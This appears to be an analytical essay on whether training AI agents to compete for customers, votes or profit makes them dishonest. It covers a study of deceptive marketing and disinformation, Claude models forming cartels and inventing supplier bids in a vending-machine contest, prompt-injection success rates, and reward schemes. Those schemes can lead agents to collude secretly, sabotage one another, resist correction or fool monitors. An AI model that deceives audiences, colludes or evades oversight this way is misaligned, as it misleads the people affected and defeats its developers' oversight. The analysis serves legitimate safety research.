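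In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the version that most people had chosen. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict what they would say about both versions. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and GPT-4o checked every message for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against the original | Harm | Before | After |
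|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections** | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false statements were often small. The product page for a sports watch case didn't mention the material, and neither did the original model's description, but the trained model described it as "soft and flexible silicone". In a post about a bombing, the trained model put the number of deaths at 80, when the news article had reported at least 78. In elections, populist rhetoric also increased after training, from 27% to 30% of messages with Qwen and from 23% to 25% with Llama. All this happened even though the models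 were instructed to stay truthful.

The effects look larger in the paper's abstract than in its table. Qwen's disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which the abstract reports as a 188.6% increase alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in "sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Text feedback, which produced the 14.0% rise, improved Llama's win rate by 5.9 points. The gains measure how far the trained model's win rate in comparisons exceeded 50%, not actual sales or votes.

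Several of the increases could be due to chance. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches out of 1,024, one for each test product. Of the six changes in the table, only Qwen's on social media is clearly too large to be chance, and Llama's fall in disinformation on the same task is borderline. The overall pattern is better evidence for El and Zou's argument. Harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, though these aren't fully independent, since some come from the same messages.

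People also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that dishonesty was the reason.

The figures suggest that most of the gain was honest. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches. If all of these had won their comparisons instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points to Llama's win rate. The other 4.6 points must have come from pitches without a detected false claim. For Qwen on social media, flagged posts could explain at most 2.4 points of the 7.5-point gain. A company that replaced the flagged messages with new ones would keep most of the benefit, so the bargain in the paper's title looks avoidable, at least at this scale.

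It is also uncertain whether the audience's approval caused the harm. Models trained on their own writing may come to invent more details whichever version a judge picks. El and Zou could test this by training a copy on versions chosen at random. If that copy invented just as much, competition for an audience would not be the cause.

### The training that Anthropic left out of Opus 4.8

There is also evidence from a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the cartels, lies and threats of earlier Claude models in the vending machine contest to two parts of their training, one that taught business skills and one that taught them to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8.

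Anderson writes that the misconduct then disappeared, but Andon Labs still found some price fixing.

According to Anderson, the misconduct began when Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents and declined when Anthropic removed that training. This timing makes a causal link plausible, and it is stronger evidence than if the misconduct had only begun with the training.

But Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was also more honest than Opus 4.7 in tests without rivals. For instance, it showed overconfidence about a tenth as often, and it was the first Claude model that never misreported flawed results in a test designed to catch this. Whatever made it more honest about its own work may also have made it lie less to suppliers.

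A less reassuring possibility is that the model had become more aware of being tested. Anthropic says the most concerning trend in Opus 4.8's training was the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders, though it found no sign that this led to worse behaviour overall. Still, a model that reasons about how it will be scored has a reason to avoid cartels in a simulation. This would fit Andon Labs' view that Opus 4.8 held back out of fear rather than on principle.

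Among later models, Andon Labs saw the old tactics return in Fable 5, and TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers. If Anthropic had restored the business training for these models, their behaviour would strengthen the case against that training. Otherwise, something else can produce the same behaviour.

A direct test would run two copies of one model that differ only in this training in the same games. Four copies would be better, one with both the business training and the training against adversaries, one with each alone, and one with neither. It would matter a great deal to developers if, say, the business training caused the lying and the training against adversaries was harmless.

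The commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2* objects to the omission because a model has to learn to deal with adversarial games. Opus 4.8's losses to fraudulent suppliers support this. At the highest reasoning setting, it ended its simulated year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Much of that gap may come from too much reasoning, but at the next setting down Opus 4.8 still ended with $5,787, 27% less than Opus 4.7's $7,971.

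The model also became easier to attack in some other settings. Anthropic tested it with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a file. When the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded this often:

| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| **Operating a computer** | 0.5% | 7.1% |
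| **Browsing the web** | 40.0% | 31.5% |

The improvement in browsing may be misleading, since testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic's summary says that its safeguards close the gap between the models in practice. But even with the safeguards, attacks on the models while they operated a computer succeeded 5.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Opus 4.7. The missing training is a plausible cause of this weakness, though resisting a hidden instruction is a different skill from resisting a dishonest supplier.

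GPT-5.5's results in the vending machine contest suggest that a model can be both honest and hard to cheat, but training a model to be both is difficult.

### Three ways to reward a group of agents

Leaving out competitive training doesn't make the problem go away, because agents that train together need some kind of reward. Anderson argues that each of the main options has its own hazard:

| Training | What earns a reward | Hazard |
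|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | The group's success | Agents follow the group even when it does something wrong |
| **Relative reward** | A larger contribution than the others' | Agents claim credit, hide their work or let others do it |
| **Competitive** | Beating or outearning rivals | Agents exploit others and seek power over them |

Cooperative training could go wrong, even though it sounds the safest. For example, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board in their attack on Hugging Face. Anderson also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains models as subagents too, but this is unconfirmed. If the agents learned to coordinate from such training, developers can at least adjust it. It would be more worrying if they had discovered by themselves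 that breaking the rules together helps them succeed.

Cooperative training may also make agents harder to supervise. If a team has to finish within a limited number of words and turns, training may favor a shorthand that people can't follow.

Relative reward is a way to keep agents from coasting on their colleagues' work. It can turn a shared task into a zero-sum game. Suppose that each of three agents receives its own score minus the average of the other two:

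| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful work** | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| **Reward** | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| **Useful work after A spoils some of B's** | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| **Reward** | 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Agent A gains 2 points by destroying 4 points of useful work. If A hid its methods so that B couldn't learn from them, the effect would be similar. Anderson gives the example of research agents that can see each other's changes to a program and start to disguise their own. No public incident so far shows this happening, so this hazard is the most speculative of the three.

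The danger in competitive training depends on how an agent can win. In noughts and crosses, an agent can win only by playing better, because the program rejects illegal moves and nothing the agent says affects the result. An agent that sells products or writes campaign messages can also win by making a false claim that the audience believes. This may be why self-play looks harmless in the reasoning tests while training to win customers or votes does not, although nobody has given models trained in these two ways the same honesty test.

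Anderson also warns that agents trained to withstand exploitation may become too attached to their current goal. An agent that has learned to distrust anyone who tries to change its mind could resist correction from its developers.

Anderson doubts that it would be enough to add another model that watches for misconduct during training and deducts points for it. As long as cheating helps an agent win, training also rewards any cheating the monitor misses, so agents may learn to cheat more subtly or to help each other hide it. In El and Zou's experiment, GPT-4o checked the messages only after training, so training did not reward the models for fooling it. If developers used the same check to penalize models during training, it would probably flag fewer messages, but they would need a different check to find out whether the messages had become more honest.
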